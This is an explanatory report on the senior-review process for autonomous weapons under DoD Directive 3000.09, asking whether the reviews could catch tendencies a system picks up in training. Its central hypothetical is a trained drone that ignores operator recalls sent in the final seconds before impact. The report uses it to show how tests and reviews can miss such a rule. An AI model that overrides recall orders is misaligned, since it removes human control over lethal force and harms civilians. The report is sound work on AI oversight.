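# Senior reviews of autonomous weapons under DoD Directive 3000.09 and whether they can detect misalignment from training

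## What the directive is, and what misalignment from training means

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the United States Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It applies to the whole department and covers a weapon's design, testing, purchase and use. Certain autonomous weapons require a senior review, in which three high-ranking officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins and three must approve it again before fielding (making it available for operational use). Both approvals carry testing requirements. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

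Engineers once wrote all the software in autonomous weapons by hand. Some of it is now produced by training, which can leave a system with a tendency that nobody chose. The reviews might be able to detect such a tendency, or they might only confirm that the weapon behaves as specified. Telling which requires knowing what counts as going wrong under the directive, and how a trained system can go wrong in ways that a hand-written one does not.

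### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its stated purpose was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, as the Federation of American Scientists reported a week later. The current text keeps that purpose.

The directive requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has settled what that phrase means. American diplomats at the United Nations defended the vagueness in 2016, on the ground that the right level of judgment changes with the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The directive has never banned autonomous weapons, and it does not require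 a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack, although many people believe it does. CSIS tried to correct both misconceptions before the 2023 reissue, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the 2023 version. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the rewrite, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. The new version set up a working group to support the senior officials in their reviews, and it tied weapons that use AI to ethical principles the department had adopted in 2020. It also changed "human operator" to "operator" in the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon.

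### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Such weapons predate the current excitement about AI. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that arguably fits the definition and has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s.

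A semi-autonomous weapon system is one whose makers intend it to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may track targets, rank the ones an operator has chosen, time the shot and home in at the end, but it may not choose whom or what to attack. A "specific target group" might be one particular formation of enemy tanks. A Just Security article criticises the directive for leaving the limits of such a group unclear, and raises the possibility that a description as broad as "any armoured vehicle" could qualify. The glossary is clearer on that point than the article suggests, because it expressly excludes general classes of target and even particular models of tank. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against one tank formation and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The glossary does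 not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems select and engage targets without further input, but an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what people *intend* them to do. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which by some accounts could run a whole mission alone, but whose operators reportedly must approve each strike. The same drone with the same software could therefore count as either, depending on how its users set it up and what they allow it to do. The reliance on intent matters for trained software, which may not behave as its designers and commanders intend.

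### Where the reviews fall in a weapon's life

A new weapon usually starts as laboratory research, then becomes a prototype that engineers try out while they reduce the technical risks. This work needs no senior review. The first senior review comes just before formal development. For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision that moves a weapon into full engineering. For other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review, when engineers have a basic design to examine. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree at this point. They review a design and the plans for testing it.

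Engineers then build the weapon and test it against its design requirements (developmental testing), and military users test it under realistic conditions (operational testing). Before fielding, the same offices review it again, this time with test results, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief. Some categories of weapon are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

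The Department of Defense uses "fielding" to mean making any weapon available for operational use, whatever the purchasing route. Sending a prototype to a combat unit counts as fielding, but tests, exercises and experiments do not.

### What counts as a failure

The directive exists to limit unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

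The Department of Defense's glossary defines a failure, which can lead to that harm, as any real or apparent loss of intended functionality, or any inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed". It lists possible causes including human error, malfunctions, software coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. It does not mean eliminating the risk, which a weapon could do by never firing.

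The directive's list of causes does not include a goal acquired in training. The list is explicitly open-ended, so it doesn't rule out such a goal, but it shows what kinds of trouble the drafters had in mind. The 2012 original, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists much the same causes in the same order, from human error through coding errors to cyber-attacks, with only small differences in wording.

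### How training differs from programming

In ordinary software, an engineer writes the rules, such as "if the fuel falls below a certain level, return to base." Another engineer can read that rule, check it against the specification and test whether the machine follows it.

A trained model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. A training program sets these numbers, rather than a person setting them by hand. In the simplest kind of training, engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, such as aerial photographs with every tank marked. The program feeds in an example, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process, often millions of times. In reinforcement learning, there are no marked answers. The model acts,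 usually in a simulator, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and the program adjusts the parameters to make higher-reward actions more likely.

In both cases people choose the examples or the scoring rule, and the behaviour is whatever scores well. For training on marked examples the quantity to be made small is an average error,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where θ stands for the parameters, f_θ(x_i) is the model's output on example i, y_i is the right answer, and ℓ measures the gap between them. The sum runs over the n training examples and over nothing else. If two settings of θ give identical outputs on all n examples, they get identical scores, even if they behave quite differently everywhere else. Which of them training arrives at depends on the starting values, the structure of the model and the habits of the training method. A reward has the same limitation, since it can only score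 situations that came up.

A model can meet its specification throughout training and still learn something other than what its developers meant. When what it learns is a goal or a disposition, this is called training-stage misalignment. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, which may not have arisen yet. A "goal" here means an outcome that the model's behaviour reliably brings about, whether or not the model wants anything in the human sense.

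### One drone, three faults

Suppose a contractor builds a drone to find and destroy mobile missile launchers inside a rectangle on the map. The drone is an autonomous weapon because operators do not select individual launchers, and "missile launchers" is a class of target rather than a specific group. It is also operator-supervised because operators can recall it by radio at any time.

The drone might have a coding error, such as two swapped coordinates in the boundary check, that makes it search a strip of land outside the rectangle. A careful reader can find the mistake in a particular line of code, and correcting that line removes it.

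It might also have a performance shortfall. Its recognition model learned from pictures of desert, and over snow it mistakes one in fifty timber lorries for a launcher. The drone is doing the job its designers intended, but doing it badly. Trials over snow would reveal the error rate, and training on more pictures of snow would probably reduce it.

Suppose the contractor used a simulator to train the part of the software that decides whether to continue an attack or break it off. The contractor rewarded it for each launcher destroyed and penalised it heavily for each recall order ignored. By accident, every simulated recall arrived at least 30 seconds before impact. Two rules would therefore earn full reward: "break off when recalled", and "break off when recalled, unless impact is only seconds away". In the last seconds of flight, the simulator had only ever rewarded finishing the strike,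 and training happened to produce the second rule. The drone obeys every recall in the simulator, and on the test range too if the testers keep to the same timing. When an operator later sees a bus pull up beside the launcher and sends a recall four seconds before impact, the drone continues the strike even though it has room to turn away.

The line between misalignment and a performance shortfall is blurred here, since a gap in the training data caused both the missed recall and the mistaken lorries. One test is whether more skill would fix the fault. A drone with better recognition would spare the timber lorries, but a drone with the wrong rule about recalls would complete the unwanted strike more reliably if its recognition and flight improved. Poor recognition also tends to cause errors scattered across many trials over snow, whereas the wrong rule causes no errors until someone sends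 a late recall.

The directive's terms cover the drone that flew on. It caused an unintended engagement by any reading. "Failure" is a slightly awkward word for what happened, because nothing had broken or degraded and the drone had always been this way, but a weapon that ignores a valid recall is not performing as intended. It is still unclear whether the evidence that reaches the senior officials would have shown them the rule before the bus arrived.

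### The 2026 order to update the directive

The directive is departmental policy, not statute, so a president can order it rewritten. Donald Trump did so on 5 June 2026 in a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War (the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025) 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that to keep up with AI's changing capabilities. The memorandum followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop a contract term barring its model from lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

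The update has to fit a policy that AI in national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House uses "reliable" to mean performing as required under given conditions, and the drone in the example does so under every condition its trainers thought of. Steerability is much more relevant to the problem. The memorandum defines it as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is a fair description of what training is supposed to achieve. But the definition requires only the ability to shape a system's behaviour, not evidence that the shaping worked.

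The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. A search in early December 2026 found no reissued directive and no report of one, but this is thin evidence that none was issued. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, still gave 25 January 2023 as the date of 3000.09 on 13 August, but that was three weeks before the deadline. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the Pentagon's next milestones for a new command devoted to unmanned weapons, and these did not include a revised directive. The department may also have reissued the directive without announcing it. In April 2026 it approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, a separate document, without public disclosure, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

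Congress could meanwhile write some of the directive's testing protocols into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, through provisions in the annual defence bill that NOTUS described in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the reference, and the paragraph numbers below come from it.

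## Which weapons must go through senior review

By default, paragraph 1.2.c requires senior review of any autonomous weapon system that the department wants to develop or field. However, the directive excludes some systems altogether and exempts others only from senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for a weapon that would otherwise need it. An exempt weapon must still go through the directive's testing and a legal review, whereas nothing in the directive applies to an excluded system.

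### What the directive leaves out

Paragraph 1.1.b excludes seven categories from the directive. Four matter little here, namely unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance. The other three are cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that chooses and attacks computer networks by itself therefore needs no senior review under this directive.

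An unarmed surveillance drone also does not need senior review, but somebody may arm it later. Human Rights Watch, which analysed the 2023 text with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, noted complaints that early armed drones had escaped proper review because they first flew without weapons. It thought the new wording on modified systems might address those complaints. It also noted that the directive applies only to the Department of Defense and so does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

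The exclusion for systems that are not weapons depends on the meaning of "weapon system". The directive's glossary does not define the term and refers readers to the department's general dictionary of military terms.

Laboratory research and experiments come before either review, so a team can train a model, install it in a prototype and test it on a range without the three officials' approval. Paragraph 4.1 requires both reviews when the department will develop a weapon and then field it. That wording suggests that a weapon bought ready-made would need only the second review.

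### The flow chart

Figure 1 of the directive is a one-page chart for working out whether a proposed weapon needs senior review. It comes down to five questions, the first two of which share a box:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, because it is not substantially different from what officials approved?
2. Do its makers intend it only for semi-autonomous use?
3. Is it an operator-supervised system that defends crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that fires only at materiel (equipment rather than people)?
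4. Is it an operator-supervised system that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again firing only at materiel?
5. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against materiel?

A weapon does not need senior review if the answer to any of these questions is yes. Otherwise, the three officials review it, and if they reject it, the department may not develop or field it.

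Questions 2 to 5 are the four exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d, which words them more precisely than the chart does. The semi-autonomous exemption covers only weapons that their makers don't intend to act autonomously in any mode. A drone that can be switched between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes therefore needs review, but a drone whose software could find and attack targets on its own does not, provided nobody intends to use it that way. Under paragraph 2.12.c, combatant commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

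The exemption for crewed platforms and staffed installations covers only "local defense" against attacks that arrive very quickly or in overwhelming numbers. The launcher does not have to be at the site it protects. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles, paragraph 1.2.d.(3), is looser because it sets no condition on the speed or size of the attack. A supervised gun protecting a robot boat would qualify even against a single slow attacker. The last exemption might cover a device that disables a drone's electronics without striking it.

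None of the five questions is about how engineers produced the software. The answers are the same for a defensive weapon that learned when to fire through reinforcement learning as for one that follows hand-written rules. Sorting weapons by target, purpose and supervision is a reasonable way to rank the harm they might do, but a poor way to tell which might have developed unintended tendencies.

Supervision is an especially weak proxy. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if it is *designed* to let operators step in, so the drone that ignored late recalls still qualifies. If the contractor had built it to protect a ship from incoming missiles, it would have been exempt from senior review, even though training had partly removed the safeguard that the exemption relies on.

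### Who answers the questions

The military department, command or agency that wants the weapon has to submit it for review, so in practice it makes the first judgment about whether a review is necessary. It can ask the working group of Pentagon officials for advice, but the directive does not require it to. Paragraph 2.2.b requires the acquisition chief to ensure that purchasing rules call for a written record whenever someone decides that a weapon is exempt. That record "should" exist before formal development and again before fielding.

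Human Rights Watch asked for more clarity about who is responsible for deciding when a review is required. The written record would help an auditor challenge the decision later, but it would not help the three senior officials, who may never see the weapon.

### Two weapons and a language model

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then flies into it. According to Just Security, Russia deployed one called the V2U in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence says it can find, select and strike targets without an operator. An American equivalent, sent to destroy any air-defence vehicle in a given valley, would need senior review. It would not count as semi-autonomous, because it would select its own targets from a general class. It would also be used to attack with lethal force, so neither the two defensive exemptions nor the exemption for non-lethal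 force would apply. It would still need review even if an operator could recall it.

The same munition would be exempt as semi-autonomous if its makers intended operators to approve every strike. This distinction can be contested in practice. For example, some analysts called the Turkish Kargu-2 drone fully autonomous because of how a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes.

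A warship's missile defence system is a much easier case. It detects incoming missiles, ranks them and fires without waiting for the crew to choose each target, because they might be too slow. A sailor watches and can stop it. The system is exempt from senior review because its targets are materiel, the ship has people aboard and the attack is time-critical. It would lose the exemption if its makers removed the sailor's ability to stop it, or if the navy planned to use it against targets ashore.

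A language model that recommends targets may never go through senior review. Suppose it reads intelligence reports and drone footage, then gives an officer a ranked list of buildings to strike. The officer picks from the list and orders an aircraft to attack. If the department treats the model as planning software rather than as part of a weapon system, the directive and its testing requirements do not apply. If the department counts the model as part of a weapon system, the testing requirements would apply. But the model would still be exempt from senior review as long as the officer selects the targets, because the directive's glossary lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do.

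This arrangement is defensible because the directive was written mainly out of concern about machines that use force without anyone choosing the target, and here the officer chooses. But the protection the officer provides depends on what he or she can check. An officer who knows the area may notice a wrongly labelled building near the top of the list, but has little chance of noticing that the model consistently ranks a certain kind of building too high or leaves some options out.

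### AI in the targeting process

This part of the military already uses general-purpose models. Claude, Anthropic's language model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, according to NOTUS. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, though many people would have shared the work of approving them. American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war. NOTUS attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data and does not report that a model chose the target.

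The Pentagon expects to give AI a larger role in targeting. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, has a new chapter on the future, which Bloomberg reviewed in a report carried by NDTV. The chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

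In June the Pentagon announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described them as "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using other software. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

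A system that initiates attacks while a human monitors it sounds much more like an operator-supervised autonomous weapon than a semi-autonomous one. If it were a weapon system and its job were attack, it would need senior review. But it is hard to say what the department would submit for review. The missile strikes only the target it receives, so on its own it looks semi-autonomous. The agents that chose the target carry no explosives and may run on servers far away. Just Security finds no clear place for such agents in the directive's definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, the network would go through the chart as one system.

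Congress could also regulate these models without changing the definition. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a separate bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, aims to set review and verification requirements for "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons.

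### The record of reviews

No weapon has been publicly confirmed to have gone through senior review. In 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Human Rights Watch quotes the statement from the trade publication Breaking Defense. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, an unnamed official declined to confirm whether any weapon had gone through review since. He said only that officials were "constantly having conversations about weapon systems to see how they fall under the directive".

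In December 2023, DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had still not confirmed whether any system had been through the review process or was going through it. A year later, DefenseScoop (2024) found officials "tight-lipped" about both the systems and the outcomes. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

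The 2019 statement could simply mean that nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, but it is equally consistent with the services describing their weapons in ways that met an exemption. Reviews may also have taken place in secret since then. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true, so they have no record from which to judge how thorough senior reviews are.

In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a human in the loop (Congressional Research Service, April 2026). If the official meant that an operator selects every target in practice, then every American weapon is semi-autonomous and the senior review has no weapons to examine.

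Congress has tried to get more information through three successive defence acts:

- Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the secretary to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to explain the change. Had the department reissued the directive on the September 2026 deadline, the briefing would have been due by 3 October.
- Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029. The first was due by 31 December 2025.
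- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the secretary to notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days. It also adds legal reviews to the annual report.

These duties require informing the committees, not the public. The annual report may have a classified annex, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws. The *Defense Primer*, published almost three months after the first report was due, describes the requirement but does not mention an actual report.

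### The waiver

Under paragraph 4.2, any of the four officials who act as reviewers at one or both stages may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The request therefore comes from someone who would otherwise have helped to judge the weapon. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

Human Rights Watch calls the waiver one of the directive's "significant loopholes" and wants the department to limit its use. Its objection is strongest for weapons that attack people. No defensive exemption covers these weapons, so they must go through senior review, the directive's special check on them, unless that review is waived.

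Officials have defended the process as a whole more than the waiver. Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive prohibits no particular weapon but "lays out requirements". In its announcement, reposted by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department stressed that every weapon needs extensive testing, reviews and management oversight before approval. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense welcomed the flow chart and the working group as help for programme staff, and saw no major new limits on development. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) took much the same features as a sign that the department wanted to field autonomous weapons faster.

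The officials are right that a waiver does not cancel the testing. Paragraph 4.2 waives only the requirements of section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, so the duty to test in section 3 still applies. But a waiver does remove the requirement for three senior officials to verify that the testing was good enough for the harm the weapon could do. An urgent need is also likely to leave less time for tests, which makes that check more valuable.

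Section 1061 partly addresses the criticism. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice requirement extends to "any successor directive", so a rewrite of 3000.09 would not end it. But the secretary has 30 days after issuing the waiver to send the notice, so the weapon could already be in use by then.

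## What the two senior reviews check

A weapon that needs senior review and has no waiver must meet seven criteria before formal development and another seven before fielding. Paragraphs 4.1.c and 4.1.d list them, and three officials must "verify" each one. None of the fourteen mentions model training, but some are broad enough to give an official grounds to ask about it.

### The officials and the working group

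The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff vote in both reviews. The research chief votes only in the first and the acquisition chief only in the second. Requests for review go to the under secretary for policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

This arrangement leaves some of the best-informed officials without a vote. The research chief oversees and evaluates developmental testing under paragraph 2.3.e, but votes on a weapon only while few results are available. The director of operational test and evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons under its oversight have met the standards for realistic testing, never votes. Neither does the chief digital and AI officer, who issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons.

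All three send representatives to the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the department created to help with the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The policy under secretary appoints its chair. The other members come from the offices of the acquisition under secretary and the general counsel, and from four parts of the Joint Staff: the directorates for strategy (J5), communications and cyber (J6) and force structure and resources (J8), and the chairman's legal counsel.

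The group helps the three officials consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests". A service can also ask it in advance what problems a weapon might face during a review. But the group only advises, and the directive gives it no power to demand evidence from a contractor or run its own tests, so it depends heavily on what the service submits. Its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, which excludes contractors' engineers and most academic specialists, although the group could presumably still consult them. The AI office's representative is probably the member most likely to ask how a contractor trained a model.

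### The criteria side by side

The table groups the Department of Defense's criteria by subject. The numbers in brackets show their order in the directive.

| Subject | Before formal development (4.1.c) | Before fielding (4.1.d) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | (1) The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. | (1) Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, its doctrine and its operators' training allow that judgment, and allow careful and lawful use. |
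| Limits on engagements | (2) The design keeps engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. If the weapon cannot stay within them, it stops or asks an operator. | No separate criterion |
| Risks to non-targets | (3) The design and the concept of employment account for risks to non-targets. | No separate criterion |
| Failures | (4) The design, including its safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features, minimises the probability and consequences of failures. | (2) Engineers have implemented those features, and a monitoring regime is in place for changes in environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. |
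| Testing | (5) Plans are in place for verification, validation and testing under realistic conditions, to a standard that matches the harm the weapon could do. | (3) Verification, validation and testing assess the weapon under realistic conditions, and have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. |
| Operators' understanding | No separate criterion | (4) Operators and commanders have, and use, adequate training and doctrine for understanding what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. |
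| Controls | No separate criterion | (5) Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and activate or deactivate its functions. |
| AI principles | (6) Plans are in place to ensure consistency with the department's AI Ethical Principles and its Responsible AI Strategy. | (6) The deployment and use of the AI will be consistent with both. |
| Law | (7) Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. | (7) Lawyers have completed a legal review. |

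At the first review the weapon is still a design, so for testing and the AI principles, officials can only check that "plans are in place". The weapon exists by the second review, and the criteria are more demanding. However, the phrase "have been demonstrated", or something close to it, applies only to people's ability to exercise judgment over the weapon and use it lawfully, and to engineers' ability to reprogram it quickly. Safety and security features need only "have been implemented". For the AI principles, officials verify that use of the AI "will be consistent" with them, which is a forecast.

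The testing criterion is oddly weak on a literal reading. It requires tests to "assess" the weapon's performance and reliability but sets no minimum score. In practice, officials would be unlikely to approve a weapon that had done badly, and paragraph 1.2.a requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons function as anticipated. The research chief is also supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. But the criteria don't refer to these thresholds, so the three officials must decide how much confidence is sufficient.

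Only the first review's list includes limits on engagements and risks to non-targets. The drafters may have expected the testing criterion to cover them in the second, since paragraph 1.2.a also requires testing to show that weapons stay within their limits. But the omission could matter for the drone that ignores late recalls. Before formal development, the officials would see a design in which the drone breaks off when an operator recalls it. Before fielding, they would see a clear recall procedure and, presumably, a demonstration in which it worked. They could find every criterion met without anyone having checked that the trained drone follows its design until impact.

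### The legal review

The service that wants the weapon must have lawyers review it, in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel. Under paragraph 2.9.c, the lawyers must address whether the weapon is consistent with all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The directive doesn't list the questions they should ask, but lawyers conventionally judge a weapon by its intended use and expected effects. For example, they ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets.

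Lawyers reviewing a trained weapon rely on design documents and test results to know what effects to expect. A lawyer reviewing the drone would learn that operators can recall it, and might count that as a protection for civilians. The lawyer would learn about the drone's late-recall rule only if the engineers had already found it.

Some legal reviews also have to be quick. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the required information. A supervised gun that defends a base against drones may well be exempt from senior review, so the legal review could be the main outside check on it. The memo also requires approvers to use test results that another service or agency has already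 accepted. This saves time, but everyone who relies on those results will also miss any problem the original tests missed.

### Unanticipated emergent behaviour

The directive uses the word "training" only for the training of people. Its closest reference to machine learning is a requirement that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon's algorithms "on new input data". Anyone who wants to use the directive to ask about a model's training therefore has to rely on its more general phrases.

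One of these is in section 3.a, which requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The glossary doesn't define the term. Engineers often call behaviour emergent when it arises from many parts interacting, as when a swarm of drones bunches up although no engineer programmed it to. A rule that a model picked up by accident in training would also fit the ordinary meaning of the words.

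An official who took the phrase seriously could ask the contractor to look for such rules. The contractor would list the conditions that stayed constant throughout training, then vary them one at a time. For the drone, a simple chart of when recalls arrived in the simulator would show none in the last 30 seconds before impact. A few trials with recalls in that window would then expose the problem.

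But a service could also comply by logging and explaining any surprises in its planned trials, and the log would be empty if there were none. Section 3.a doesn't specify how hard anyone must look. It also treats the analysis as part of testing, so the analysis would naturally focus on what the weapon does in tests. If the conditions that trigger a disposition never arise in a test, the disposition produces no behaviour to analyse.

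### Target selection and engagement logic

Before formal development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Criterion 4.1.c(3) gives "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what they might consider. In a trained model, much of this logic is spread across the parameters, and the nearest thing to a written version is the scoring rule used in training.

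An official could therefore ask to see the drone's reward function, and for evidence that the drone had learned the rule its engineers intended rather than another rule that scores equally well. Or the official could accept a diagram with boxes labelled "detect", "classify", "check boundary" and "engage", and an arrow showing that a recall ends the attack. The diagram would accurately show the design, but not what the drone had learned.

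This criterion's timing is a bigger problem than its wording. Officials apply it before formal development, when the final model may not exist yet. The review before fielding has no equivalent criterion, even though the model exists by then and someone could examine it.

### Auditable data sources

Paragraph 1.2.a(2) requires weapons to have technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Data sources" may include training data, but the phrase could equally refer only to the sources a weapon uses in operation, such as its sensors and maps.

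If "data sources" includes training data, the officials could ask for the training examples and the simulator, and for an independent team to review them. If it doesn't, a description of the sensors and a flight recorder might be enough. Even on the broader reading, the data only has to be *auditable*, and the paragraph doesn't require anyone to audit it. The paragraph also requires only "appropriate" technologies and data sources, and it doesn't define "relevant personnel". If the contractor's engineers count, the requirement might not oblige anyone in government to understand the data.

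The two senior reviews also do not directly check the requirement for auditable data sources. It enters the reviews only through the AI Ethical Principles, which use similar language. The officials' criteria do include the other two items in paragraph 1.2.a(2), which cover safety and security features and human-machine interfaces.

### The AI Ethical Principles

The secretary of defense adopted five principles for the department's use of AI on 21 February 2020. Paragraph 1.2.f sets them out:

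- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, including through auditable methods, data sources and design documents.
- Reliable: the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
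- Governable: engineers design the AI to fulfil its intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The Traceable principle gives officials the best grounds in the directive for asking about training, because it expressly covers "development processes", and training is the main process by which engineers develop a model. An official could request the datasets, the reward function and the reasons for each change to it, records of training runs that went wrong, and an interview with the engineers. However, the principle concerns what personnel understand, and "appropriate" understanding could mean almost anything. A service might satisfy a less demanding official with a two-page description of the model and proof that programme staff had taken a course on AI.

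The "governable" principle is more directly about behaviour. An official could use it to insist that the contractor test the drone's recall function after training, at every stage of flight, because training can undermine a control that worked in the original design. But an official who read the principle leniently could accept a single successful recall. The part about deactivation also applies to systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", so it helps only after the behaviour has appeared.

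The Equitable principle might also apply, since "unintended bias" reasonably describes a model that has learned to rank a certain kind of building too high on a target list. But most readers would probably take the principle to be about unfair treatment of groups of people, and a service could address it on that reading.

The Reliable principle partly hinders an inquiry into training because it requires testing only within a system's defined uses. A programme manager could cite it when refusing to test a weapon in unusual situations. The principle wouldn't excuse the gap in the drone's testing, since recalling a drone is clearly part of its defined use.

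The directive leaves much of the interpretation to other documents. The research chief and the chief digital and AI officer are supposed to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". They could decide that Traceable requires full training records, or much less, without anyone rewriting the directive. The AI office publishes a toolkit for applying the principles at every stage of development. CDAO's web page *Responsible AI* stated in September 2025 that the office did not develop or deploy AI that was out of line with them. Outsiders can't tell from this broad commitment what evidence about a trained weapon would reach the three officials.

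### Is the Responsible AI Strategy still in force?

The sixth criterion in both reviews also refers to the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan for putting the principles into practice. The directive's definition of "robust AI" relies on the strategy too, and section 3 requires testers to confirm that a weapon's AI is robust. If the department has cancelled the strategy, the officials are supposed to check weapons partly against a plan that is no longer in effect.

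The strategy is probably still in force. The Department of the Air Force still listed it on its website in March 2026. In June the White House rescinded a 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance", but did not name the strategy, which is about two years older than the memorandum. The White House also told agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with the new memorandum, so the department may still revise or cancel the strategy.

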